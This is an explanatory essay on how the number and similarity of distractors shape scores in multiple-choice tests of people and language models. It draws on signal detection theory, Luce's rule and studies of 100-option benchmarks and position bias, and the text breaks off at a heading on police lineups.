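# How the choice of distractors raises or lowers scores in AI capability and interpretability tests

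## What a score on an identification test measures

An identification test gives a test-taker sets of options, each with exactly one right answer, and counts how often the test-taker picks it. School examinations and police lineups work this way, as do many tests of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to 1914, when Frederick Kelly devised the Kansas Silent Reading Test as a quick measure of reading comprehension. The format is still popular because marking it is quick and takes no judgement. But the score depends on the wrong options as well as on the test-taker, so changing those options can change the score a lot even if the test-taker stays the same.

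### A listener who knows periods but not composers

Suppose a listener can tell by ear whether a piece comes from the late eighteenth century or the twentieth, but cannot tell apart two composers of the same period. The listener also knows when each composer lived. They hear a movement from a string quartet by Joseph Haydn (1732–1809) and have to pick its composer from four names.

If the other three names are Stravinsky, Bartók and Shostakovich, the listener can rule out all three by period, and the expected score is 100%. If they are Mozart, Boccherini and Dittersdorf, all contemporaries of Haydn, the listener can't rule out any of them by period and has to guess among four names, so the expected score is 25%. For mixed lists, the expected score is 1 divided by the number of eighteenth-century names, including Haydn's, so it is 50% with one contemporary and 33% with two.

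Such listeners are probably common. Bufford, Thai and colleagues (2016) note that psychologists have documented sensitivity to period style well but have done very little work on individual composers. Some studies that look like tests of recognizing composers could also be tests of recognizing periods. In *Bach, Mozart, and Beethoven*, Raman, Kriegsman and colleagues (2020) asked people to sort piano excerpts by those three composers into three groups. People managed it, and with real recordings the musically trained did not do much better than the untrained. But Bach died before Mozart was born, so people could have done a good part of the sorting by period alone.

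Results are much weaker when the composers are close in time. *Where Does Haydn End and Mozart Begin?* (Kempfert and Wong, 2018) cites an informal online quiz in which visitors judged whether a string quartet was by Haydn or Mozart. Even the most experienced group averaged no more than 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The visitors were self-selected, so the figure is rough.

### The basic terms

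In the listener's test Haydn's name is the *target* and the other three names are *distractors*. (Psychophysics, the study of how judgements depend on physical stimuli, calls them foils; research on police lineups calls them fillers.)

The *candidate pool* is the larger collection from which the tester draws the distractors for each trial. Say the pool holds 39 names, nine of them contemporaries of Haydn and thirty from the twentieth century, and the tester draws three at random each time. The list then contains no contemporary in 44.4% of trials, one in 42.8%, two in 11.8% and three in 0.9%. The listener's expected score is

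0.444 × 1 + 0.428 × 1/2 + 0.118 × 1/3 + 0.009 × 1/4 ≈ 0.70,

or 70%. A different mix in the pool would give a different number.

The *chance level* is the accuracy of picking uniformly at random, which is 1/m with m options. With four composers to choose from, it is 25%, whether the options include Stravinsky and Bartók or Mozart and Boccherini. It is a weak standard for judging a score because it doesn't depend on how easy the distractors are to rule out.

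The *blind baseline* is the accuracy someone can reach from the options alone, without hearing the music. On the list with Stravinsky, Bartók and Shostakovich, Haydn is the only eighteenth-century name, and a person who has seen a few such lists may learn to pick the odd one out. An uneven answer key also raises the blind baseline. Kempfert and Wong built a statistical model that tells Haydn's quartets from Mozart's by their notes, with accuracies above 84%. In their main collection, 203 of the 285 movements are by Haydn, so anyone who answers "Haydn" every time scores 71%. A result on that collection therefore has to beat 71% rather than 50%. On their smaller collection of 54 Haydn and 53 Mozart movements, the same strategy scores only about 50%.

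The *control baseline* is the score of a stand-in that lacks the property being tested. If the property is the ability to recognize individual composers, the listener who can recognize only periods is such a stand-in. This listener scores 100% when the distractors are the three twentieth-century names. A connoisseur of Haydn would too, so scores on that list can't be used to distinguish the two listeners.

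### Picking, knowing, producing and reconstructing

*From Contextualism to Contrastivism* (Schaffer, 2004) argues that asking whether someone knows p is incomplete, because knowledge relates a person, a proposition and a contrast. Someone knows p *rather than q*. Schaffer's example is Mikey, who can tell Coke from Sprite but not from Pepsi. Mikey knows that the drink is Coke rather than Sprite, but not that it is Coke rather than Pepsi. In the same way, a listener who can tell Haydn from Stravinsky but not from Mozart knows that a piece is by Haydn rather than Stravinsky, but not that it is by Haydn rather than Mozart.

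Schaffer's opponents, the contextualists, still treat knowledge as a relation between a person and a proposition, but they let the meaning of "knows" shift with the alternatives that matter in the conversation. The dispute makes little difference to how we read test scores, because on both views nobody can say whether the listener knows the composer without specifying the alternatives. A reader who rejects both views and thinks the listener does not know who wrote the piece has to accept that someone can score perfectly on a choice set without any knowledge of the answer.

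People can also answer correctly using knowledge the test isn't meant to measure. In *Scientific comparison of Mozart and Salieri*, Simkin (2011) put ten one-minute clips online, five by each composer, and 11,207 people identified the composer correctly 61% of the time on average. They got 66.7% of the Mozart clips right but only 55.3% of the Salieri clips, which Simkin attributes to some people having heard the Mozart before. If a fraction *f* of the Mozart clips was familiar, and people judged the unfamiliar ones no better than they judged Salieri, then 0.667 = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.553, which gives *f* of about 26%. This estimate is uncertain because a general tendency to answer "Mozart" would produce the same gap. Still, some quiz-takers told Simkin they had recognised the pieces, so part of the 61% measures memory for recordings rather than an ear for style.

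Producing an answer is a different task again. Without the four names, the listener might offer "something from the late eighteenth century", or perhaps "Mozart", and the score on Haydn's quartets may fall to zero. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) state the difference formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A question Q has a set A of correct answers among all possible texts, and a free response R is right if it belongs to A. In a multiple-choice test, the model receives Q with one member of A and several texts outside it, and only has to pick out the correct one. It may manage that without being able to produce any member of A.

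Chandak and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems that exist in both multiple-choice and free-answer formats. They measured how closely each marking method agreed, problem by problem, with a rule-based check of the model's free answers. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors were false positives, where the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong when it had to write the answer. Agreement was 0.97 when a small language model compared the free answers with the reference answer.

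The gap also appears in commercial products. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots one day's news questions with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2–71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models did the marking. The ranking of the six chatbots stayed the same, whereas Chandak and colleagues found that the ranking changed when they compared 17 models on two science-heavy benchmarks. One likely reason is that the news chatbots' scores were further apart to begin with (from 69% to almost 96% in the main study), so a drop of 11 to 22 points was less likely to reorder them.

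Removing the options is not always a fair way to measure ability. Many questions rely on their options to show what sort of answer is wanted. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single right answer. Sometimes choosing is also the skill being tested, as when a model has to judge which of two drafts is better. Such requests seem to be a small part of ordinary use, since Balepur and colleagues estimate that 7.2% of the queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask for an evaluation or a comparison.

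In their review *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) distinguish identification, in which a program uses brain activity to pick a stimulus from a known set, from reconstruction, in which it has to produce a replica of the stimulus. Reconstruction requires far more information. Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits, since log₂ 4 = 2, while writing out a quartet movement requires every note in four parts. In *Identifying musical pieces from fMRI data using encoding and decoding models*, Hoefle, Engel and colleagues (2018) matched brain activity to the right one of two pieces of music in 76.8% of cases, and each correct match provided at most one bit of information.

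### Inflated or deflated against what?

We can judge whether a benchmark score is inflated, or a test unfairly hard, only after someone has said what the score is supposed to measure.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of validity from educational testing, where it means the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores. On this view, which the paper notes is widely but not universally held, validity depends on the claim as well as the test. In the paper's example, an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is decent evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, uses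 the term *construct validity* for how well a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

In identification tests, a claim about what a test-taker can do is always a claim about how well it can tell the target from certain alternatives, even if the claim doesn't name them. Those alternatives are the *intended comparison set*, whether or not the test included them. A score is *inflated* if it is higher than the same test-taker would get against the intended comparison set, and *deflated* if it is lower.

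Someone might draw two claims from the listener's 70% score on distractors from the mixed pool.

To test the claim that the listener knows the period, the alternatives should be composers of other periods. Against three of those the listener would score 100%, so the 70% is 30 points too low as a measure of this claim. The listener lost those points by failing to tell the composer from contemporaries in the pool, a skill the claim doesn't cover.

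If the claim is instead that the listener knows the composer, the alternatives have to include the composers whose music sounds most like Haydn's. The listener would score 25% against Mozart, Boccherini and Dittersdorf, so the same 70% is inflated by 45 points.

| Distractors in the test | Expected score | Read as "knows the period" | Read as "knows the composer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three twentieth-century composers | 100% | accurate | inflated by 75 points |
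| Three at random from the mixed pool | 70% | deflated by 30 points | inflated by 45 points |
| Three contemporaries of Haydn | 25% | deflated by 75 points | accurate |

To some extent, this lets a tester find a use for any score by choosing a claim afterwards that the score supports, but that claim will be modest. The tester with the twentieth-century list can truthfully report that the listener tells Haydn from Stravinsky, but few people would be impressed. Salaudeen and colleagues would count this as a proper use of the result, since they argue that a measurement too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

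A harder problem is that the claim may be vague. "Knows the composer" could mean "can tell Haydn from his contemporaries", as above. It could also mean "can usually name the composer of whatever the radio is playing". In that case the right comparison set is the station's playlist, which might be a lot like the mixed pool, and 70% could be about right. Whoever makes the claim has to specify which meaning they intend, because no statistic can determine that.

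### The same question in tests of AI systems

A *multiple-choice benchmark* is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare language models. Each question has one right answer and several distractors, which are meant to sound plausible and catch misunderstandings. The headline figure is usually the share of questions for which the model picks the right option.

A *feature* is a direction or unit inside a neural network (the web of simple numerical units that makes up a language model) that is active on some inputs and inactive on others. Researchers write short explanations of features, such as "active on names of composers". They can test an explanation by giving it to a person or a model, along with a mix of inputs, and asking which inputs activate the feature. The inputs that don't activate it are the distractors.

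A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's internal activity. Naselaris and colleagues describe linear classifiers that do much the same with brain scans. Researchers can use an untrained network as a control. If a probe predicts the property just as well from that network, then the probe's success on the trained network is no evidence that the trained network learned the property.

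*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activity while it runs. A steering test may have no list of options, but researchers still have to choose a comparison. If a random vector of the same size changes the behaviour just as much, the effect is not evidence that the chosen vector has the meaning they gave it.

In all of these settings, a score can depend on how many distractors there are, how similar they are to the target, and whether the options contain cues, meaning anything that gives the answer away to someone who has not seen the question. These three factors can vary independently. Adding ten more twentieth-century composers to the list with Stravinsky, Bartók and Shostakovich lowers the chance level from 25% to 7%, but the listener who can recognise only the period of a piece still scores 100%. If Mozart instead replaces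 one of the original three, the listener's score drops to 50% while the chance level stays at 25%.

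## How the number of options changes accuracy

Test-takers can rarely rule out distractors with certainty. They usually have a noisy impression of each option, so every extra distractor adds another chance that a wrong option will look better than the target by luck. Signal detection theory, which psychophysicists use to describe judgements made under noise, gives a formula for accuracy with any number of options.

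### The signal-detection formula

Suppose each option gives the test-taker some evidence that it is the target, and the test-taker picks the option with the most. The evidence for a distractor varies from trial to trial along a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evidence for the target varies in the same way, but its mean is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the test-taker's *sensitivity*. If d′ is 0, the target looks no different from the distractors. If d′ is 2, the evidence for the target is on average two standard deviations higher than the evidence for a distractor.

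Say the target's evidence on one trial is x. A single distractor falls below x with probability Φ(x), the share of the standard normal distribution that lies to the left of x. If the m − 1 distractors vary independently, they all fall below x with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). To get the accuracy, we average this over all values of x, weighting each by φ(x − d′), the density of the target's evidence at x:

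P(m) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

With two options the formula reduces to Φ(d′/√2), and with d′ = 0 it gives the chance level, 1/m. These are some other values:

| Sensitivity | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 76% | 55% | 34% | 8% |
| d′ = 2 | 92% | 82% | 67% | 32% |
| d′ = 3 | 98% | 96% | 90% | 68% |

The test-taker in each row is equally good throughout, and only the list gets longer.

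Researchers mostly use the formula in reverse to find d′ from an observed accuracy. The standard table for this is in Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, which covers 2 to 1,000 options. It replaced an older table that was sometimes wrong in the first decimal place. For 70% correct with four options, researchers using the older table could be sure only that d′ was between 1.42 and 1.57. The revised value is 1.49. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, recomputed the integral and got almost the same values.

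The table also gives the sensitivity needed to be right half the time: 0 with two options, 0.84 with four, 1.47 with ten and about 3.2 with a thousand. The requirement keeps rising, but ever more slowly, because the best of many random distractors is only a little better than the best of somewhat fewer. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, used this to build an approximation for list lengths that the table leaves out. Accuracy is roughly Φ((d′ − A)/B), where

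A = (√(16 + 25 ln(m − 1)) − 4)/3 and B = √((ln(m − 1) + 2)/(ln(m − 1) + 1)).

It is accurate to within two percentage points. With 100 options, A is 2.48, so a test-taker needs a d′ of about 2.5 to get half the answers right.

### The guessing correction

A much older way to compare tests of different lengths is to subtract the points a test-taker would get by guessing. Suppose the test-taker knows a fraction k of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives the corrected score:

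k = (p − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

k is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. If people either know the answer or guess, k stays the same however many options there are.

When a test-taker has partial information, the corrected score falls as options are added. With d′ = 1, it is 0.52 with two options, 0.40 with four, 0.27 with ten and 0.07 with a hundred. The correction removes the points from pure guessing, but not the advantage that a vague impression gives on a short list. So a fall in the corrected score doesn't prove that the test-taker got worse, or that the score on the short list came from some trick.

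We can check whether language models know or guess by looking at their mistakes. A model that guesses at random should choose all the distractors about equally often. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, and found that a language model's choice of distractor reveals a lot about its ability beyond whether it was right. This is much more consistent with models having partial knowledge than with random guessing.

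Know-or-guess may be roughly right for some tasks. If a model works out a sum and then looks for its answer in the list, the length of the list should make little difference. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared 5 with 11 options and found no significant difference for GPT-4o and the Llama models on grade-school mathematics, although all the models showed a significant difference on a set of short reasoning puzzles. The mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because if sensitivity stayed constant, a model that scores 95% with 5 options would still score 90% with 11, and a test of a few hundred questions can miss a gap of that size.

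### The Luce choice rule

Signal detection has a rival that also allows for partial information. In Luce's rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, every option has a fixed strength and the chance of picking it is its share of the total. If each distractor has strength 1 and the target has strength e^β, accuracy is

P(m) = e^β/(e^β + m − 1).

Machine-learning researchers call this rule the softmax function. Under it, adding options never changes the odds between two existing options. If someone picks Haydn three times as often as Mozart from a list of two, the ratio should still be three to one on a list of twenty.

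Both rules can fit any accuracy at a single list length, but they predict different accuracies as the list grows. Suppose a test-taker scores 75% with two options, so that d′ is 0.95 and e^β is 3. With four options, signal detection predicts 54% and Luce's rule predicts 50%. With eight, the predictions are 37% and 30%, and with a hundred, they are 8% and 3%. Luce's rule is equivalent to a signal-detection model in which the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. The Gumbel distribution has a fatter upper tail, so a long list more often contains a distractor that looks extremely good.

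Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023, *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?*) tested which of the two rules gives a steadier estimate of memory strength as the list of options grows. If a rule is right, its estimate should be the same for every list length. In the first experiment, 30 students saw four coloured circles for a second, then picked the colour of one circle from 2, 4, 8 or 16 colours. All the options were on the screen, so a longer list put no extra load on memory. The average d′ was 1.79, 1.86, 1.98 and 1.84, with no clear trend, while β climbed from 2.42 to 3.07. In the second experiment, another 30 students saw five photographs of objects and picked the one they had seen from 2, 4 or 8. Both estimates rose, d′ from 1.42 to 1.61 and β from 1.71 to 2.30. With each parameter held constant across list lengths, signal detection fitted the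 answers significantly better in both experiments.

This is decent but not overwhelming evidence for signal detection. Robinson and colleagues also report that d′ varied less than β across list lengths, with standard deviations of 0.21 against 0.55 for colours and 0.24 against 0.41 for objects. But β is also larger on average, and the difference is less striking when the variation is measured as a share of the average, at 11% against 20% for colours and 16% against 20% for objects. Their result also conflicts with a 2021 analysis by Klaus Oberauer, who compared many combinations of memory models and found that softmax fitted better. Robinson and colleagues reply that a good fit can come from a model's flexibility, whereas a parameter is less likely to stay constant across different tests by accident.

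*Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* offers another candidate, which replaces the normal distribution with one that describes the smallest of many random values. It reports that an experiment with larger choice sets supported its main prediction. None of this work involves language models or lists of a hundred options.

### A spelling test with one hundred options

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) gave language models lists of Korean sentences and asked for the number of the one sentence that contained a spelling or spacing error. They kept a sentence as a distractor only if three spell checkers all accepted it, and as a target only if all three rejected it. They also threw out cases where Korean usage allows two spellings. This left 750 sentences in all, and they made 30 targets by inserting common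 errors.

They used the same 30 targets with 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options. For each target and number of options, they ran 1,000 trials, drawing new distractors and shuffling the order every time, so a model's accuracy at each number of options is based on 30,000 answers. They repeated all the trials for each of two candidate pools. The full pool held sentences from all four difficulty levels, while the easy pool held only the lower two. The difficulty score depends mostly on sentence length and the number of clauses, so the easy distractors are mainly shorter and simpler sentences.

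The test covered five models: Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and three from Korean companies, A.X-4.0 (SK Telecom), EXAONE-4.0 (LG) and HyperCLOVA X Think (Naver). With four options from the easy pool, they all scored between 97.7% and almost 100%. With a hundred, both Gemini models and A.X still scored 95% or more, but HyperCLOVA fell to 80% and EXAONE to 71%. When the options came from the full pool, every model's score fell from four options to a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro went from 98.8% to 85.7% (an appendix gives 82.7%), HyperCLOVA from 92.6% to 21.2%, and EXAONE from 81.2% to 14.0%.

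Lee and Son summarize these drops with a *Bubble Index*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the corrected score at 100 options to the corrected score at 4. The index is 0 if the corrected score stays the same and 1 if it falls to 0. On the full pool, it ranges from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.82 for EXAONE, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.26, A.X at 0.34 and HyperCLOVA at 0.77. Lee and Son interpret a high value as a sign that the four-option score overstated the model's competence, perhaps because the model relied on elimination and other shortcuts.

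The Bubble Index relies on the assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses. A test-taker with a constant d′ of 3 has an index of 0.28. With a d′ of 2 the index is nearly 0.6, and with a d′ of 1 it is 0.82, the same as EXAONE's. These hypothetical test-takers use no shortcuts, and their ability to tell the right answer from a distractor stays the same as the list grows. The index therefore combines the normal drop in accuracy from a longer list with the effects of any other problems.

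A list of a hundred sentences is also a long text, and language models often do worse on long texts. Prompts for the full pool grew from 285 tokens (the word pieces that models read) with four options to 3,084 with a hundred. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of options, Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant material: a Korean text about astronomy, its English translation, rows of symbols, or a meaningless numbered list. Each went either before or after the question, making eight conditions. Padding brought even the four-option prompts to about 1,900 tokens or more, but accuracy fell with the number of options in much the same way. With a hundred options from the full pool, the eight conditions changed the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, A.X and EXAONE by at most about 6 points, that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14, and that of HyperCLOVA by 22. The big exception was HyperCLOVA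 on the easy pool, where the English text lowered its accuracy by as much as 48 points. Length alone therefore can't explain the general decline, though HyperCLOVA is clearly sensitive to what else is in the prompt.

### How much of the drop should we expect?

Lee and Son did not compare their results with signal detection, but their published accuracies are enough to make the comparison. Each model's four-option accuracy on the full pool gives a value of d′, which the integral converts into a predicted accuracy with a hundred options. The table compares these predictions with those of the other two rules, based on the same four-option scores.

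| Model | Measured, 4 options | d′ | Know-or-guess, 100 options | Luce's rule, 100 options | Constant d′, 100 options | Measured, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 3.71 | 98% | 72% | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 3.28 | 96% | 52% | 76% | 72% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 2.38 | 85% | 20% | 46% | 57% |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 81.2% | 1.95 | 75% | 12% | 31% | 14% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 2.66 | 90% | 27% | 56% | 21% |

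The know-or-guess prediction is too high for every model, by 61 points for EXAONE and 69 for HyperCLOVA. Predictions that assume a constant d′ are close for the two Geminis, so most of their decline is what a longer list of options should produce. A.X scored 11 points higher than the constant-d′ prediction, while EXAONE scored 17 points lower and HyperCLOVA 35 points lower. The results for EXAONE and HyperCLOVA need further explanation.

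Luce's rule is about right for EXAONE and HyperCLOVA, but it is not a promising starting point, because treating the other three models as exceptions would mean accepting errors of 14, 20 and 37 points. The results with ten options also favour signal detection. The constant-d′ predictions are within about 3 points of the measured accuracy for all five models, including EXAONE (66% predicted, 64% measured) and HyperCLOVA (84% predicted, 81% measured), while Luce's rule misses A.X by 7 points. The constant-d′ predictions for EXAONE and HyperCLOVA fail mostly on the longer lists.

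The most likely cause is position bias, a preference for options in certain places on the list regardless of their content. Lee and Son shuffled the order in every trial, so about 20% of the targets were among the first 20 sentences. With a hundred options from the full pool, 71% of HyperCLOVA's answers and about 60% of EXAONE's came from those 20 positions, while about 2% of each model's answers came from the last 20. For the other three models, between 8% and 16% of answers came from the first 20.

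We can also check whether the position bias is large enough to explain the lost accuracy. Lee and Son fitted a straight line to accuracy by the target's position, in tenths of the list. HyperCLOVA's accuracy fell by 6.8 points with each tenth and EXAONE's by 4.9. At the first tenth, the lines give about 52% for HyperCLOVA and 36% for EXAONE, while constant sensitivity predicts 56% and 31%. On the easy pool, EXAONE's line gives 98% against a prediction of 97%, and HyperCLOVA's matches its prediction of 87%. Both models therefore did about as well as constant sensitivity predicts when the target came early, and lost their points on later targets. This check is rough, because the lines for the full pool drop below zero at the far end, which is impossible, and because a habit of picking early sentences would by itself help a little with early targets.

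Position bias may be more a result of HyperCLOVA failing to find the target than a cause of its errors. On the full pool, its answers fell among the first ten sentences 53 points more often than the targets did, but on the easy pool the gap was only 9 points. Perhaps the model picks early sentences when none stands out, and would have been wrong on some of those trials even without the bias.

### What the prediction takes for granted

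The calculation treats all 30 targets as equally hard, which they clearly weren't. With a hundred options, Lee and Son's 95% interval for A.X's corrected score is 38% to 74% when they treat the targets as the sample, and 54% to 59% when they treat the trials as the sample.

Allowing for unequal difficulty among the targets raises the predicted score. Suppose A.X was always right on half of the targets and 78% right on the other half, with four options. Its overall score would still be 89%. But with a hundred options it would score 100% on the first half and 26% on the second, or 63% overall, instead of the 46% in the table. This happens because the curve of accuracy with a hundred options against accuracy with four bends upwards, so a mixture of easy and hard targets always gives a higher score with a hundred options than uniform targets with the same four-option average. Unequal difficulty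 could explain why A.X beat its prediction. It can't explain why EXAONE and HyperCLOVA fell short of theirs, because allowing for it would raise their predictions further.

The formula also uses the same spread for the evidence for targets and for distractors. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three small language models, using the probabilities they assigned to their own answers to trivia questions. The evidence for right answers was more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones in all 42 combinations of model, question set and sampling setting. The models wrote these answers themselves, so the figures may not apply to picking from a list. But if the evidence for targets were one and a half times as spread out as the evidence for distractors, A.X's four-option score would predict 60% with a hundred options, close to the 57% it got. The predictions for EXAONE and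 HyperCLOVA would again go up.

Cacioli also points out that near 100%, a tiny difference in accuracy means a large difference in d′, so the estimate of d′ is most precise when accuracy is between 70% and 85%. With four options, three of the five models scored above 90% on the full pool, and all five did on the easy pool.

The formula also assumes that the options are independent. Knoblauch's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, the documentation for a widely available function that computes d′, states this as a condition. If the distractors resemble each other, a test-taker who can dismiss one can probably dismiss the rest, so extra options lower accuracy less than the formula implies. The listener with a list of twentieth-century composers is the extreme case.

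The assumption that could do the most damage is that the evidence for distractors is normally distributed. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, 2017) shows how to avoid it for classifiers that score each class separately. If the tester draws distractors at random, accuracy with m options is the average of u^(m−1) over trials, where u is the share of the candidate pool that the target beats on a given trial. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

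For HyperCLOVA the average of u³ is 0.926, which is compatible with a wide range of averages for u⁹⁹. If the target beats the same 97.5% of the pool every time, accuracy with a hundred options is only 8%. If it beats the whole pool on most trials and none of it on the rest, accuracy stays at 93%. The measured 21% lies between these limits, so a small group of very confusing sentences in the pool could in principle have caused the whole drop. A list of four would usually miss them, while a list of a hundred would nearly always include at least one. However, Lee and Son shuffled the lists, so wrong answers caused by confusing sentences should be spread evenly, whereas HyperCLOVA's were bunched at the start.

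### Longer lists and other tasks

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of options from 5 to 160 on a wider range of tasks, including medical diagnosis and choosing the passage that answers a question. On 1,000 passage questions, going from 5 options to 160 lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 99.3% to 91.2%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 95.3% to 62.2% and Phi-4-mini's from 88.0% to 28.7%. If d′ stayed constant, the five-option scores would predict about 90%, 66% and 43% with 160 options. As with the Korean test, a constant d′ accounts for nearly all of the decline in the stronger models, but the weakest model scored well below its prediction.

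Stronger models also lose accuracy on longer lists. On the diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. If d′ stayed constant, accuracy with 640 options would be about 72%. However, that prediction is based on the 5-option score, which reflects only three mistakes in 200 questions. If the true accuracy with 5 options was 96%, the prediction drops to about 53%. Extrapolating from a short list to a long one therefore requires either many questions or a short list that is hard enough to produce more mistakes.

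Like Lee and Son, Lin and colleagues found that prompt length was not the main problem. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed average accuracy by −6.5 to +6.4 points, depending on the model and task. They also found position bias. With 160 options on the diagnosis task, the three smaller models chose between 46% and 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list. Numbering the options in reverse made little difference, so the models favoured options near the start of the list rather than those with low numbers.

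Lin and colleagues then split the list into small groups, had Llama pick a winner from each, and ran the winners against each other. With 160 options, this raised accuracy by roughly 20 points. If every option came with a fixed amount of evidence, splitting the list would not change Llama's answer, because the option with the most evidence would win its group and then the final. So a good part of Llama's errors came from handling 160 options at once, even though its overall score was only 4 points below what a constant d′ predicts.

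## How the similarity of the distractors changes accuracy

For most listeners asked who composed a Haydn quartet, Mozart is a more tempting wrong answer than Stravinsky. Much of what they remember about Haydn's quartets also fits Mozart's, so hearing the quartet gives them some evidence for Mozart. The signal-detection formula leaves out this difference because it sets the average evidence for every distractor at 0.

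### Similarity as shared evidence

We can add this to the formula with a number s for how similar a distractor is to the target, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (indistinguishable). The distractor's average evidence is then s × d′, and the gap between it and the target shrinks to

effective d′ = (1 − s) × d′.

With a d′ of 2 and four options, accuracy is 82% if the distractors have nothing in common with the target. If s is 0.5 for all three distractors, the effective d′ is 1 and accuracy drops to 55%, even though the test-taker knows just as much about the target.

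A tester who can choose s after seeing the score can explain any result, so testers have to measure similarity separately. Psychologists at the University of California San Diego did this in 2020 for their model of visual memory, target confusability competition. They showed 40 people a colour and asked which of two others, always 30° apart on a colour wheel, was closer to it. The task was very easy when the two colours were 5° and 35° from the first, but people could hardly do it at 120° and 150°. Similarity therefore falls steeply close to the target, and beyond about 90° all colours are about equally dissimilar to it.

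The psychologists then gave 60 people a memory test in which they chose between a colour they had seen and another colour. They estimated d′ from the trials where the other colour was opposite the target on the colour wheel. Since they had already measured s, the model could then predict accuracy against closer colours without fitting any more parameters. For example, a colour 24° from the target has an s of about 0.35. Someone with a d′ of 1.7 should pick the target 89% of the time against the opposite colour and about 78% of the time against the one at 24°. This calculation leaves out the noise that close colours share, which the full model includes. The model's predictions matched people's accuracy at distances from 12° to 180°.

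In another experiment, people chose from 2, 8, 60 or 360 colours. The two-option trials paired the correct colour with its opposite, and the d′ from those trials predicted the pattern of answers when there were more options. This is good evidence against models in which people either remember a colour with some precision or guess. In those models, a test against the opposite colour measures only how often people guess, so it shouldn't be enough to predict how well they do when the distractors are similar colours.

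The approach needs a good measure of similarity, which is much easier to get for colours than for written answers. For a language model, the measure would also have to reflect how similar the answers are in the model's own representations, which may differ from how similar they seem to people.

### Photographs with the same subject or the same look

Two photographs can be similar because they show the same kind of thing or because they look alike. Huebner and Gegenfurtner (2012), in *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images*, tested these two kinds of similarity separately. In older experiments, people who had viewed 10,000 pictures could still tell them from distractors with 83% accuracy. But the distractors were mostly very different from the targets, so a rough memory of what each picture showed might have been enough.

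Huebner and Gegenfurtner showed 16 students 219 photographs for three-quarters of a second each, then tested them on 51. On each trial the students saw one of the 51 next to a new photograph, the distractor, and had to pick the one they had seen before. Each of the 51 had four possible distractors, which either shared its subject, looked like it, did both or did neither. An algorithm measured how alike the photographs looked by comparing their colours and the coarseness of their patterns. Another 16 students did a yes/no version, in which they saw one photograph at a time and said whether they had seen it before.

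| Distractor | Accuracy with two options | Effective d′ | Distractors mistaken for old in the yes/no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject and similar look | 79% | 1.16 | 18% |
| Same subject only | 89% | 1.75 | 7% |
| Similar look only | 89% | 1.72 | 6% |
| Neither | 90% | 1.83 | 3% |

The effective d′ in the table comes from applying the two-option formula to the average accuracies. A distractor with the same subject and a similar look cut d′ by 37% compared with an unrelated photograph, while either kind of similarity alone cut it by about 5%. The two seem to reinforce each other, perhaps because students could reject a distractor if they noticed a difference in either subject or look. But the interaction was not statistically significant, and each student had only 13 or 14 trials with each type of distractor, so the experiment can't settle whether they do.

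When another 12 students took the two-option test after a week, the differences between distractor types disappeared. The formula predicts at least some narrowing, because a similar distractor reduces d′ by a fixed percentage, so the reduction gets smaller as memory fades and d′ falls. If d′ had dropped to 0.5, a 37% cut would lower accuracy by only 5 percentage points, which a test of 12 people could easily miss.

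### Police lineups

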